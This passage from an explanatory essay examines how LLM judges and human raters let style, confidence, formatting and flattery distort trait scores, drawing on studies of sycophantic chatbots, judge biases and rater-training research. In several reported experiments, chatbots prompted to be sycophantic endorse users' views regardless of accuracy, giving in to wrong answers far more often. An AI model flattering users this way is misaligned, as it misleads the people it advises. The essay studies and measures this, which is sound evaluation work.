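Perceived sycophancy rose with the level of support, most sharply between the affirmative and sycophantic answers. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical answers to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for the two most flattering levels. The fall was especially clear for conflicts at work. Warmth was lowest for critical answers, peaked for affirmative ones and usually fell after that.

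The study doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the sycophancy levels differed in content as well as tone. A critical answer questioned the user's side of the story, while a hyper-sycophantic answer fully endorsed it. An adviser who takes the user's side whatever happened is less reliable, so readers may have been right to trust the flattering answers less.

The results don't rule out halo either. In most of the situations, scores for trust, competence and warmth fell together, which could happen if readers found excessive flattery unpleasant and their bad general impression lowered all three. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where warmth rose again for the hyper-sycophantic answers but trust and competence did not recover in the same way. At least in that setting, readers seem to have distinguished warmth from trustworthiness.

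Users who talked to a chatbot themselves reacted somewhat differently. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed political topics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and another 198 used one of the four for feedback on their emails. The first version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, the second to be mildly sycophantic, and the third to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions about its manner.

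People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the version without special instructions. However, in a separate test where a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, it was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

The participants didn't see these test results, and a chatbot that disagrees with someone about politics isn't necessarily more accurate on that topic. Their lower trust may have been a response to disagreement, a cooler tone or both. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in respect, satisfaction or trust between the version without special instructions and the two sycophantic ones. As in the other study, more flattery brought no measurable benefit, but it didn't clearly reduce trust either, possibly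 because the chatbot flattered these users directly, whereas Yu and Rau's participants read answers to prepared scenarios.

### Sarcasm, shortness and wrong facts

LLM judges can read several versions of the same answer without remembering the earlier ones, so the rewriting experiment is easier to run on them. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite one chatbot's answers to be sarcastic, as short as possible, or bland and repetitive, telling it not to change or remove any factual claim. For a fourth version, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand.

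GPT-4o-mini was again the judge and compared every version with answers from an older model. The chatbot's score fell by 96% when its answers were sarcastic and by 63% when they were short, but by only 13% when each answer contained a wrong fact and by 8% when the answers were bland.

Some of these penalties may be reasonable, since most users don't want an obnoxious assistant, and compressing an answer can remove useful explanation even if it keeps every claim. The small penalty for false facts is harder to defend. But the judge was choosing the better answer overall, so the result mainly shows how much weight the judge gave to different faults. There would be evidence of halo if the judge had also given the sarcastic answers lower scores for correctness.

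Feuer and colleagues compared a range of models and asked judges for separate verdicts on style, correctness and three other criteria. Averaged over four judges, the style verdicts correlated at .999 with the overall verdicts, and the correctness verdicts at .88. This is consistent with a strong influence of style, but models that write better may also be correct more often.

Later work separates the features of style more carefully. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) distinguishes a preference for polite or emotional wording from a preference for elaborate answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists length, assertiveness, sentiment and sycophancy as separate sources of bias, and adds such features to existing answers to test judges. A polite rewrite is often also longer, so if its score differs from the original's, the comparison can't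 show whether politeness or length caused the difference.

### Confident wording in research papers

The most careful rewriting experiment used research papers, not chatbot answers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, once in a more confident style and once in a less confident one. The prompts told it to keep the content, length and structure the same. Six LLMs then reviewed the versions one at a time and gave each an overall score from 1 to 10.

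Every reviewer gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hedged one:

| Reviewer | Confident version higher | Hedged version higher | Average scores, confident and hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 and 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 and 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 and 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 and 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 and 7.7 |
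| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 and 5.3 |

The remaining papers received the same score in both versions. Chance can't explain the differences in average scores over 504 papers, but it can affect the scores of any single paper. When Gemini reviewed the same text repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, much larger than the average effect of confident wording.

Small changes in the average score can still affect whether a paper is accepted. With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the hedged one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL scored nearly every paper far above the mark, so the wording almost never changed their decisions.

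Hedges seem to matter more than emphatic words such as "clearly". When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell for all three reviewers tested this way. Removing emphatic words had a smaller effect, which was significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All six reviewers also scored the hedged versions below the original papers, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. However, the hedged versions differed much more from the original style than the confident versions did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6.

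The written reviews provide some evidence that the effect spreads across traits. The researchers counted how often a review praised or criticised each aspect of a paper. Confident wording improved reviewers' views of the presentation most, but it also improved their views of the methods, theory and contribution. A confidently worded paper may well be better presented, but its wording gives little reason to think better of the method, unless the reviewer takes the authors' confidence as evidence about it.

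Because of that exception, the result depends on whether the content stayed the same. The hedged versions scored .998 out of 1 for similarity to the originals on a measure that compares the overall meaning of passages, but such a measure can miss a change from "is" to "may be". On AlignScore, a measure of factual consistency, the hedged versions scored .895 and the confident versions .965. The hedged versions' score rose to .935 when the researchers removed hedges and emphatic words from the comparison. AlignScore thus seems to count some of the added hedges as changes in what the paper claims, and an LLM reviewer might do the same.

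The prompts were meant to keep the strength of each claim fixed while changing how confidently the paper stated it. This is difficult because, if authors write that their results "appear" to support a conclusion, a reviewer may reasonably infer that they see a weakness. Preferring the confident version is more clearly a mistake when the reviewer can check the evidence in the paper and should reach the same verdict either way.

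### Formatting and length

Formatting is easier to separate from content because headings and bullet points don't make a claim weaker or stronger. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of chatbot answers, one in plain prose and the other formatted with markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. Both answers had the same content, so the ideal verdict was a tie. The paper measured bias as the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose. It measured length bias the same way, using pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better.

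| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

A value of 0.76 could mean that the judge chose markdown in 88% of pairs and plain prose in 12%, with no ties. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, but they differed on length. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answers. When the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of pairs, so the judges that tended to reject padded answers could still detect missing content.

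Markdown may make an answer easier to read. Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, the four judges with a strong preference for markdown chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what users want, but the gap between them and the four judges suggests that readability explains only part of those judges' preference.

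Like the sarcasm experiment, this one measured which answer a judge preferred overall. A judge could prefer markdown and still give both answers the same score for accuracy. To find out whether formatting causes halo, researchers would need to collect a separate accuracy score for each version. They would also need to test current judges, because the five judges tested date from 2024 and 2025.

### Spelling and fluency

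Poor or simple English seems to affect some LLM judges less than confidence or formatting does. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also rewrote the research papers to resemble the English of native or non-native writers, changing vocabulary and sentence structure without adding mistakes. None of the six reviewers showed a significant preference in the main comparison, and the two versions received almost identical average scores.

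The rewrites might have been too subtle to reveal a bias. To check, the researchers instructed three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to style. GPT-5.5 then scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as it scored the other version higher, and the other two reviewers also clearly favoured the native version. The reviewers could detect the difference, but it had mostly not affected their scores until the prompt made style relevant.

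*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) gives similar evidence about an LLM-based system that scores written responses. Simpler words and sentences had little or no effect on its scores, and spelling errors made a noticeable difference only when more than 30% of the characters were wrong. Repeating text generally lowered the score. In earlier studies that the paper cites, human raters scored texts with spelling errors very differently from texts without them. People may therefore be more influenced by poor spelling than LLM judges are, although these studies didn't compare the two on the same texts.

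Spelling can still change an LLM's verdict when the judgement depends on a few words. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used questions that invited a stereotype, such as which of two people lacked stamina when the text gave no clue. Four LLM judges read an AI answer and decided whether it pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typos or informal spelling, or removed punctuation, and asked the judges again.

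When about a third of the words were selected for typos, Llama 3.1 8B changed 10.7% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4 changed 1.7%. The least robust judge switched from "neutral" to "biased" far more often than from "biased" to "neutral". At first sight, the typos had made the answers seem more prejudiced.

The apparent effect of style on an unrelated trait may come from the judge failing to read the text properly, which is more likely than a general bad impression. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole answer to see that it is neutral, while a single name may be enough to make it seem to take a side. If typos obscure "we don't have any information about", the judge may pick up only the name that follows. The researchers designed the changes to preserve the meaning but didn't check each altered answer.

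### Neutral rewriting

One possible remedy is to rewrite every answer in the same neutral style before grading it, so that the grader can't favour confident or friendly wording. This could work for accuracy, but not for warmth or clarity, because rewriting would hide differences that the grader is supposed to score. Researchers would have to grade those traits from the original answers.

Rewriting answers in a neutral style can also introduce errors, and hedges are again the main difficulty. A neutral version that turns "may cause" into "causes" makes an honest answer overconfident. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines this kind of distortion in language models' paraphrases of scientific findings. In its human experiment, people saw a finding written by a person next to a model's version and chose the one that stated the claim more confidently. It would be sensible to compare chatbot answers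 with their neutral versions in the same way before grading the neutral versions for honesty.

### Statistical control

Another approach is to adjust the scores instead of the answers. The adjustment should remove only the part of the score difference that comes from wording, because confident answers may also be correct more often. Suppose confident answers average 1 point more for accuracy than hesitant ones, and they deserve 0.6 of that point. Subtracting the full point would put them 0.6 points too low. A rewriting experiment can provide the right adjustment, 0.4 points in this case, because it measures how much the wording adds when the content is the same.

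That number applies only to the judge and style feature that the researchers tested. In Soumik's comparison, a correction that lowered the scores of long answers would have helped with Llama 3.3 70B but worsened Claude Sonnet 4's preference for short answers.

Analysts can also control how much style counts toward an overall verdict. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 LLM judges to compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as correctness and level of detail, using a separate call for each attribute. A statistical model then weighted the attributes to predict the better answer from these comparisons. Learning new weights from reference labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on held-out pairs.

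Agreement with the labels can rise without style losing influence, because many of the labels were human or AI preferences, which may themselves favour a certain style. In one dataset the preferred answers tended to be wordier, so weights learned from it would reward length. In another they tended to be less wordy. To remove the influence of style, an analyst would have to set its weight to zero rather than learn it from the labels.

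Even setting the weight for style to zero fails to remove its influence if style has already affected how the judge rates other attributes. Suppose correctness has a weight of 2 and assertiveness a weight of 1, and that an attribute counts as +1 if answer A has more of it and −1 if answer B does. If A is more assertive but B is more correct, the log-odds of choosing A are 1 − 2 = −1, a probability of about 27%. Setting the weight for assertiveness to zero lowers this to 12%, as it should. But if A's assertive tone has convinced the judge that A is also more correct, the log-odds are 1 + 2 = 3. Removing assertiveness only lowers them to 2, so the model still chooses A with a probability of 88%.

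Cao and colleagues found that two judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they preferred the same answer, but on 85.9% when they preferred different ones. For factual accuracy, agreement in the second case was only 64.2%. Such halo could produce this pattern, since the judges' overall preferences may have influenced how they judged the facts. Or they may have disagreed about the facts first and chosen different answers for that reason, in which case there was no halo.

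### Instructions to ignore style

Telling graders to ignore style is the easiest remedy, but it requires them to notice an influence that Nisbett and Wilson's students denied. The crowdworkers who judged misplaced answers had explicit instructions to rate relevance and factual accuracy separately, but didn't fully manage to.

LLM judges respond to some instructions about style, as the reviewers did when a prompt told them to reward it, but that doesn't establish that the opposite instruction would work. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried different review prompts in preliminary tests, the direction and statistical significance of the effects stayed the same. All the reviewers had explicit criteria but still favoured confident wording.

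More elaborate prompts can bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's. Soumik combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and had each judge compare every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points. But those people may also have favoured certain styles, so a judge could agree with them more and still be influenced by style. Giving the judge the rewritten pairs again with the new instructions would test this directly, by showing whether the gap in accuracy scores has closed.

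## Whether fewer rating errors mean more accurate ratings

Researchers who compare prompts, rating forms or judges often prefer the one whose scores show less halo, less leniency and a wider spread. They infer that scores with fewer rating errors are more accurate, meaning closer to the reference scores. This inference can fail, as it does when a grader in the five-answer example mixes up the two traits.

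Suppose this grader swaps the warmth and honesty scores of every answer. The honesty scores of answers A to E become 6, 5, 3, 2 and 4 instead of 6, 2, 4, 5 and 3. Both columns still average 4, both have the correct standard deviation of 1.41, and the correlation between them is still 0, so the measures of leniency, central tendency and halo show no error. But B, the least honest answer, now has the second-highest honesty score, and D, the second most honest, has the lowest.

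The mean squared error, the average of the squared differences from the reference scores, reveals the problem. For honesty, the scores of the grader who swaps the traits differ from the reference by 0, 3, −1, −3 and 1. The squares add up to 20, so the mean squared error is 4, and it is the same for warmth. The halo grader who scored each trait halfway between its reference score and the answer's overall mean has a mean squared error of only 0.25. The two graders' averages are equally good, but the other two measures favour the grader who swaps the traits, whose error is 16 times as large. The halo grader's traits correlate .60 instead of 0, and the scores have only 79% of the correct spread. Even someone who gave every answer a 4 without reading it would have an error of 2, half that of the grader who swaps the traits.

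A judge is unlikely to swap two traits this completely, but one that mistook bluntness for honesty would make a similar error, and its scores could also have a believable average and spread.

### Four parts of accuracy

In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach divided the accuracy of a set of ratings into four parts:

- Overall level (Cronbach's "elevation") is whether the average of all the scores is right.
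- Differences between answers ("differential elevation") is whether each answer's average over the traits is as far above or below the overall average as it should be.
- Differences between traits ("stereotype accuracy") is whether each trait's average is right relative to the others, for example whether the answers as a whole are warmer than they are honest.
- Each answer's profile ("differential accuracy") is whether the grader sees that a particular answer is better on one trait than its other scores would suggest.

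Answer B's reference scores are 2 for honesty and 5 for warmth, which average 3.5. Both traits average 4 over all the answers, so from B's average alone we would expect 3.5 on each trait. B is 1.5 points below that on honesty and 1.5 points above it on warmth. The grader who swaps the traits reverses these differences.

The squared errors in the four parts add up to the mean squared error. For six graders of the five answers they are:

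| What the grader does | Overall level | Between answers | Between traits | Profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to every score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds 1 to honesty, subtracts 1 from warmth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Halves each distance from 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Averages each trait with the answer's overall mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adds or subtracts a point on both traits of answers they like or dislike | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
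| Swaps the traits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Leniency distorts the overall level, or the differences between traits if the grader is lenient on one trait and severe on another. Central tendency shrinks the differences between answers and their profiles. It would also distort the overall level and the differences between traits if the reference averages were not both 4.

Halo can distort an answer's scores in two ways. A grader may pull the trait scores toward each other, which shrinks the differences between them but leaves their average unchanged, or add a point to every score because the answer is likeable, which preserves the differences but makes the average too high. Unless a measure of halo distinguishes these errors, researchers can't use it to determine which uses of the scores are still safe.

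To rank chatbots by their average over all traits, a developer mainly needs accurate differences between answers. Errors in the overall level of scores and in the differences between traits cancel if the same grader scores every chatbot. Even the grader who swaps honesty and warmth would produce a perfect ranking. A ranking by honesty alone also depends on each answer's profile across traits, and that grader would rank the chatbots by warmth instead. Chance errors in single answers largely cancel over hundreds of answers, so the main concern is errors that keep favouring the same chatbot.

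All four parts matter when each score has to reach a fixed pass mark. Errors in the overall level are especially harmful because scoring more answers doesn't reduce them.

A developer who wants to find one chatbot's faults needs correct profiles and correct differences between traits. A grader who is generous about honesty and strict about warmth makes every chatbot look honest and cold. Comparing the chatbot with others that the same grader scored removes this error, but it can't restore a profile that halo has flattened.

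### How error measures relate to accuracy in practice

The invented graders show that small rating errors and poor accuracy can occur together, but not how often they do. In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), Murphy and Balzer combined ten studies in which people rated other people, with 1,096 participants in total. They correlated measures of halo, leniency and range restriction with Cronbach's four measures of accuracy.

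The average correlation between error measures and accuracy was .05, so the error measures accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variance in accuracy. Murphy and Balzer also looked for conditions under which error measures might be good guides to accuracy and found none. Even the 90th percentile of the correlations, after statistical corrections, averaged only .11. They advise against using error measures as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

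The relation between rating errors and accuracy may be so weak partly because the errors are defined inconsistently, as Saal and colleagues documented. Some definitions compare scores with the midpoint of the scale instead of with the scores people deserve.

A correlation can also miss a relation that isn't a straight line. Suppose one grader scores every answer 1 point too low, one scores accurately and one scores every answer 1 point too high. In the five-answer example, their averages are 3, 4 and 5, and their mean squared errors are 1, 0 and 1. The correlation between average and error is 0, although the average determines the error. The same can happen with halo, because correlations between traits can be too low as well as too high. Some of the weak results may therefore come from how researchers measured the errors, which is still a reason not to rely on those measures.

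### Training people to avoid errors

If rating errors caused most inaccuracy, teaching people to avoid them should make ratings more accurate. In rater error training, trainees learn what halo and leniency are, see examples and are told not to commit these errors. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reviews many studies in which such training reduced the errors, but only three studies published before 1981 had also measured accuracy.

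In a 1975 study by Borman, rater training reduced halo, but the validity of the ratings did not clearly rise or fall. Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) used short videotapes of actors whose scripts determined how well they did each part of a job. Training again reduced halo without improving accuracy. In a study by Bernardin and Pence (1980), accuracy fell in some cases after training.

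The usual explanation, which Stamoulis takes from Bernardin and Buckley, is that trainees learn a new habit, or "response set", of giving lower scores that differ more between traits, whether or not the person being rated deserves them. Trainees may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted to see.

The habit would make even a perfectly accurate grader less accurate. Suppose answer A deserves a 6 for both honesty and warmth. A grader who has learned to distrust high and matching scores might lower the warmth score to 4. The average of all ten scores then falls from 4 to 3.8, the average gap between an answer's two scores widens from 1.6 to 2 points, and the correlation between the traits falls from 0 to −.55. By the usual standards, the grader shows less leniency and less halo, but the mean squared error has risen from 0 to 0.4.

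An LLM judge might react the same way to a prompt that warns it against halo and leniency. None of these studies tested that, so researchers who add such a warning should check the scores against reference scores as well as check the correlations.

### Training on shared standards

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative called frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters what good and poor performance look like. The trainer defines each trait and describes behaviour at different levels. Trainees then rate practice cases and learn which scores were correct and why.

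In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) used 108 raters to compare error training with a similar programme aimed at accuracy. Error training reduced halo but did not make ratings more accurate, whereas the accuracy programme did. Raters who received both did worse than those who received only the accuracy programme, as one would expect if error training teaches a harmful habit.

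Later reviews confirm that training raters on shared standards makes them more accurate, but disagree about how much. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis found that trained raters were on average .83 standard deviations more accurate than untrained ones (d = .83). *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), an update with over four times as many studies, found d = .50. If accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the older estimate and 69% by the newer one. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) report both figures in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* and mention the number of studies and the choice of accuracy measure as possible reasons for the difference.

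The choice of measure matters because training doesn't improve every kind of accuracy equally. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on a measure by Borman that correlates a rater's scores with the reference scores separately for each trait. The grader who swaps honesty and warmth would get 0 on this measure, while one whose only error is leniency would get a perfect 1. Similarly, frame-of-reference training in Stamoulis's experiment improved accuracy on the differences between people, the differences between traits and the profiles, but not on the overall level.

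These gains are partly built into the method, because trainees learn the experts' standards and researchers then measure how closely the trainees' scores match the experts' scores. If experts on chatbot answers trusted confident prose too much, training would teach others the same mistake, and researchers would still count the result as an improvement in accuracy.

It is also uncertain whether error training spoils the benefit, as Pulakos's result suggests. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues gave one group of students a programme that combined error training with training on standards and on observation. That group's ratings of how well an employee did the assigned tasks were closer to the experts' ratings than the other groups' were. But each group had only 15 to 19 people, and participants signed up for sessions that fit their schedules, so the groups may have differed from the start.

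All of this evidence comes from people rating people. The nearest equivalent for an LLM judge is a prompt that describes each score and includes some scored examples. Such a prompt helped GPT-5 score clock drawings, though mainly at the top of the scale. A separate test is needed to find out whether the same approach makes honesty ratings of chatbot answers more accurate.

### When a large error still matters

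Defenders of error measures can reply that a large error is serious whenever there is a trustworthy reference to measure it against. Borman (1977) had such a reference in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors in the Judgment of Human Performance*. Fourteen experts agreed almost perfectly about the performances that 146 other people then rated (the experts' median intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was .97).

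If a grader's average is two points too high against a reference like that, the difference in level alone adds 4 to the mean squared error, however accurate the grader is in other respects. But a correct average puts no upper limit on the mean squared error, as the grader who swaps traits shows. Researchers can therefore use reference scores to reject a grader for a large rating error, but not to accept one for having none.

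Judges differ in how much of their error comes from rating too high or too low on average. On the Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's audit, this accounts for about 60% of Sonnet 4.6's mean squared error but under 3% of Llama 3.3 70B's.

Murphy and Balzer's correlations are consistent with this reply. If most participants in the ten studies made only moderate errors, we could learn little from the data about a judge that is far too severe.

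Borman also found that raters who were accurate about one job were only moderately likely to be accurate about another (an intraclass correlation of .46). Halo and range restriction were reasonably consistent across the two jobs, but leniency was not. If the accuracy of LLM judges varies in the same way, a judge's accuracy on one kind of answer is only weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

### Judges that are consistent but wrong

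Researchers who lack reference scores sometimes check whether an LLM judge gives the same verdict twice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges that chose the better of two AI answers, and measured position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. A judge without this bias should choose each position half the time when it sees every pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 62%, yet both had a test-retest reliability above .95.

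A judge can be both consistent and biased, since one that always chose the first answer would repeat its verdicts perfectly. The researchers ran the judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so high consistency was to be expected. But consistency does not imply bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias, at 0.4 percentage points from an even split.

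Repeated verdicts differ more often when sampling is more random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so ordinary pairs would probably produce less disagreement. About 11 repetitions were enough for a majority vote to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. But if the judge favours the wrong answer, more repetitions make the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

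Even agreement with people can be a poor guide to accuracy if they judged something other than the trait of interest. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, Norman and colleagues found almost the same chance-corrected agreement for Llama 3.3 70B (a kappa of .47) and Claude Opus 4.6 (.49). On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, Llama's kappa was .28 and Claude's .88. Agreement with the preference labels would not have shown a developer which model was the better judge of factual accuracy.

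### Agreement about quality but not about hard cases

A judge can also agree with people about which answers are good overall but differ from them on particular traits. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* examines this with SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Eight people and 17 fairly small LLMs scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Separate many-facet Rasch models for the people and the LLMs estimated each summary's quality and predicted every score.

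The study defines the hardness of a case, meaning one summary rated on one trait, as the average absolute difference between the actual and predicted scores. Human and LLM estimates of quality correlated .37, but their hardness values correlated only .15. The gap was wider with only the three expert raters and the seven larger LLMs, with rank correlations of .69 for quality and .09 for hardness.

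Noise explains some of the gap, because a hardness value for one trait is based on a quarter as many scores as an estimate of a summary's quality. When the researchers averaged hardness over all four traits, the correlation rose to .28. The rank correlation was still .18, compared with .37 for quality, so noise in single traits probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The LLMs and the people differed most on particular traits. The study counted a case as hard if its value was above the median for that group of graders. By this standard, 75% of the consistency scores were hard for the LLMs and 51% for the people. Coherence scores were hard more often for the people (57%) than for the LLMs (35%).

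"Hard" is a misleading name for some of these cases. Suppose a summary is coherent, fluent and relevant but contains a serious factual error, and every judge correctly gives it 5 on the first three traits and 1 on consistency. The model has only one number for the summary's quality, so it predicts a consistency score well above 1. The residuals are large even though the judges agree and are right. The researchers warn that large residuals can reflect structure the model leaves out, as well as disagreement between judges.

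In Cronbach's terms, the estimates of quality mainly concern differences between answers, while the residuals also contain each answer's profile. A high correlation on quality is therefore weak evidence that an LLM judge will find the one trait on which an otherwise good answer fails. The researchers partly predicted from the text which cases would be easy for people but hard for LLMs, and they suggest sending those cases to human graders. Before relying on this, a developer would need reference scores for some of the cases to check whether the LLMs had made mistakes or noticed a real fault.

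## Whether graders judge observable items free of their general impression

Researchers who replace a trait rating with observable items hope that halo will affect the result less. Their argument for decomposition has three premises:

- An observable item requires less inference than a trait.
- Graders therefore judge it with less influence from their general impression of the answer.
- The items together represent the trait.

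If all three premises are true, the combined score should contain less error than a trait rating. Choosing items that represent the trait is a separate problem, since the items could miss part of what people mean by sycophancy even if a grader judged every one correctly. Experiments can test the other two premises, which concern the grader.

People who write grading criteria often assume that a grader's general impression has less influence on criteria that require less inference. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, requires every criterion to be clear, to cover exactly one aspect and to have a score that doesn't depend on the other criteria. Wording alone can't guarantee that independence, because a judge that has just marked an answer down on one criterion may be harsher on the next, even if the criteria don't refer to each other.

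### How much a grader has to infer

Statements about sycophancy can require very little inference or a great deal:

| Statement about the answer | What the grader has to decide |
|---|---|
| Praises the user's question | Whether the answer contains such praise |
| Repeats the user's false date without correcting it | Whether the date appears, and whether a correction does |
| Praises the question more than it deserves | How much praise the question deserves |
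| Gives in too easily when the user objects | How good the objection was, and how much resistance it called for |
| Seems eager to please | What motive would explain the wording |
| Is sycophantic | Which of these things matter, and how much |

A grader can settle the statements about praise and the false date by quoting the answer. Quoting helps less with the statements below them, such as "seems eager to please", which is a small trait rating even though it describes how the chatbot behaves. Even "praises the user's question" needs some judgement, since "Good question!" may be praise or just a habit of speech.

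Many statements that researchers call behavioural are closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. Contreras wrote 240 statements for language models to use in describing themselves, and intended them to be about observable tendencies, not inner states. One was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", which a reader can check fairly well by comparing the request with the answer. Another was "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question", which a reader can check only by deciding how complex the question is and what length would suit it. A third was about expressing agreement with opinions the model disagrees with, which nobody can check without knowing what the model would otherwise have said.

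A yes-or-no item isn't necessarily observable either. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 yes-or-no judgements about whether an AI answer had followed part of its instructions. Some items were about the order or number of things in the answer, while others were about whether it had kept to an assigned role or met a general standard of quality.

Items that need little inference aren't always easier for LLM judges. GPT-4o was right on 61% of the items about order but 79% of those about style and tone, while gpt-oss-120b did better on order (95%) than on style and tone (87%). These figures come from a benchmark that contains only items on which four LLM judges had at first disagreed, so it leaves out the concrete items that every judge gets right.

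There is still good reason to expect less halo when the text clearly answers the question. Suppose the log-odds that a judge says yes equal the strength of the evidence plus the judge's impression of the answer, which is 1 if favourable and −1 if unfavourable. If the question is whether the answer corrects the user's date, and it plainly does, the evidence might be 4. The judge then says yes 99% of the time with a favourable impression and 95% with an unfavourable one. If the question is whether the praise was excessive, and the evidence is evenly balanced at 0, the figures are 73% and 27%.

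On this account, halo depends on how decisive the evidence is, and even a concrete item can be hard to judge. An answer that mentions "the autumn of 1989" in passing, without pointing out the user's mistake, only half corrects the date, so a judge's general impression could decide the verdict. Pan and colleagues found that judges go wrong more often in such disputed cases. On 506 judgements that two people had also made, four LLM judges matched the human verdicts 96.6% of the time when all four agreed. When the four disagreed, their majority verdict matched only 69.5% of the time.

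### Scales that describe behaviour

Psychologists tried to bring ratings closer to observable behaviour long before LLM judges existed. In 1963, Smith and Kendall introduced what became known as the behaviourally anchored rating scale, which attaches descriptions of behaviour to points on the scale. To make one, people who know a job collect examples of good and bad work and sort them by trait. Experts then try to match each example to its trait, and the developers drop any example on which too few experts agree. The experts also rate how good or bad each remaining behaviour is, and this rating determines its place on the scale.

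On such a scale for honesty, the description next to a 2 might be "states a guess as a fact". This is more concrete than "low honesty", but the rater still gives one score for the whole trait. A rater who never saw the described behaviour still has to infer which description fits the person best.

In *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974), 30 graduate students rated three professors who had taught them in the previous year. They used scales with descriptions, scales for the same traits without descriptions, and scales for traits chosen in advance. All the ratings showed leniency and a form of halo called composite halo, but there was no evidence of two other forms. The descriptions therefore removed neither leniency nor composite halo, although three professors are too few to reveal small differences between the scales.

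Reviewers came to similar conclusions. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis suggested in 1975 that the strength of anchored scales may come mainly from the careful choice of traits, and less from the descriptions. Landy and Farr reviewed research on performance ratings in 1980, concluded that the format of the scale made little difference to the quality of the ratings, and called for a halt to research comparing formats.

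Latham and Wexley's behavioural observation scales, from 1977, are closer to decomposition. The rater reports how often a person did each of several described things, such as summing up the main points of a lecture, and the answers are combined into a score. Latham and Wexley claimed that this was simpler because the rater only had to observe and record behaviour, without making complex judgements about performance.

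Murphy, Martin and Garcia (1982), in *Do behavioral observation scales measure observation?*, tested this claim in two experiments with 91 students, who rated videotaped lectures. The researchers used the results of the first to construct a frequency scale for clarity and speaking style. In the second, students rated lectures on this scale and on an ordinary graphic scale, either immediately or after a delay. The frequency ratings correlated more strongly with the general judgements when students had to rely more on memory. Murphy, Martin and Garcia concluded that such scales measure "traitlike judgments" rather than observations.

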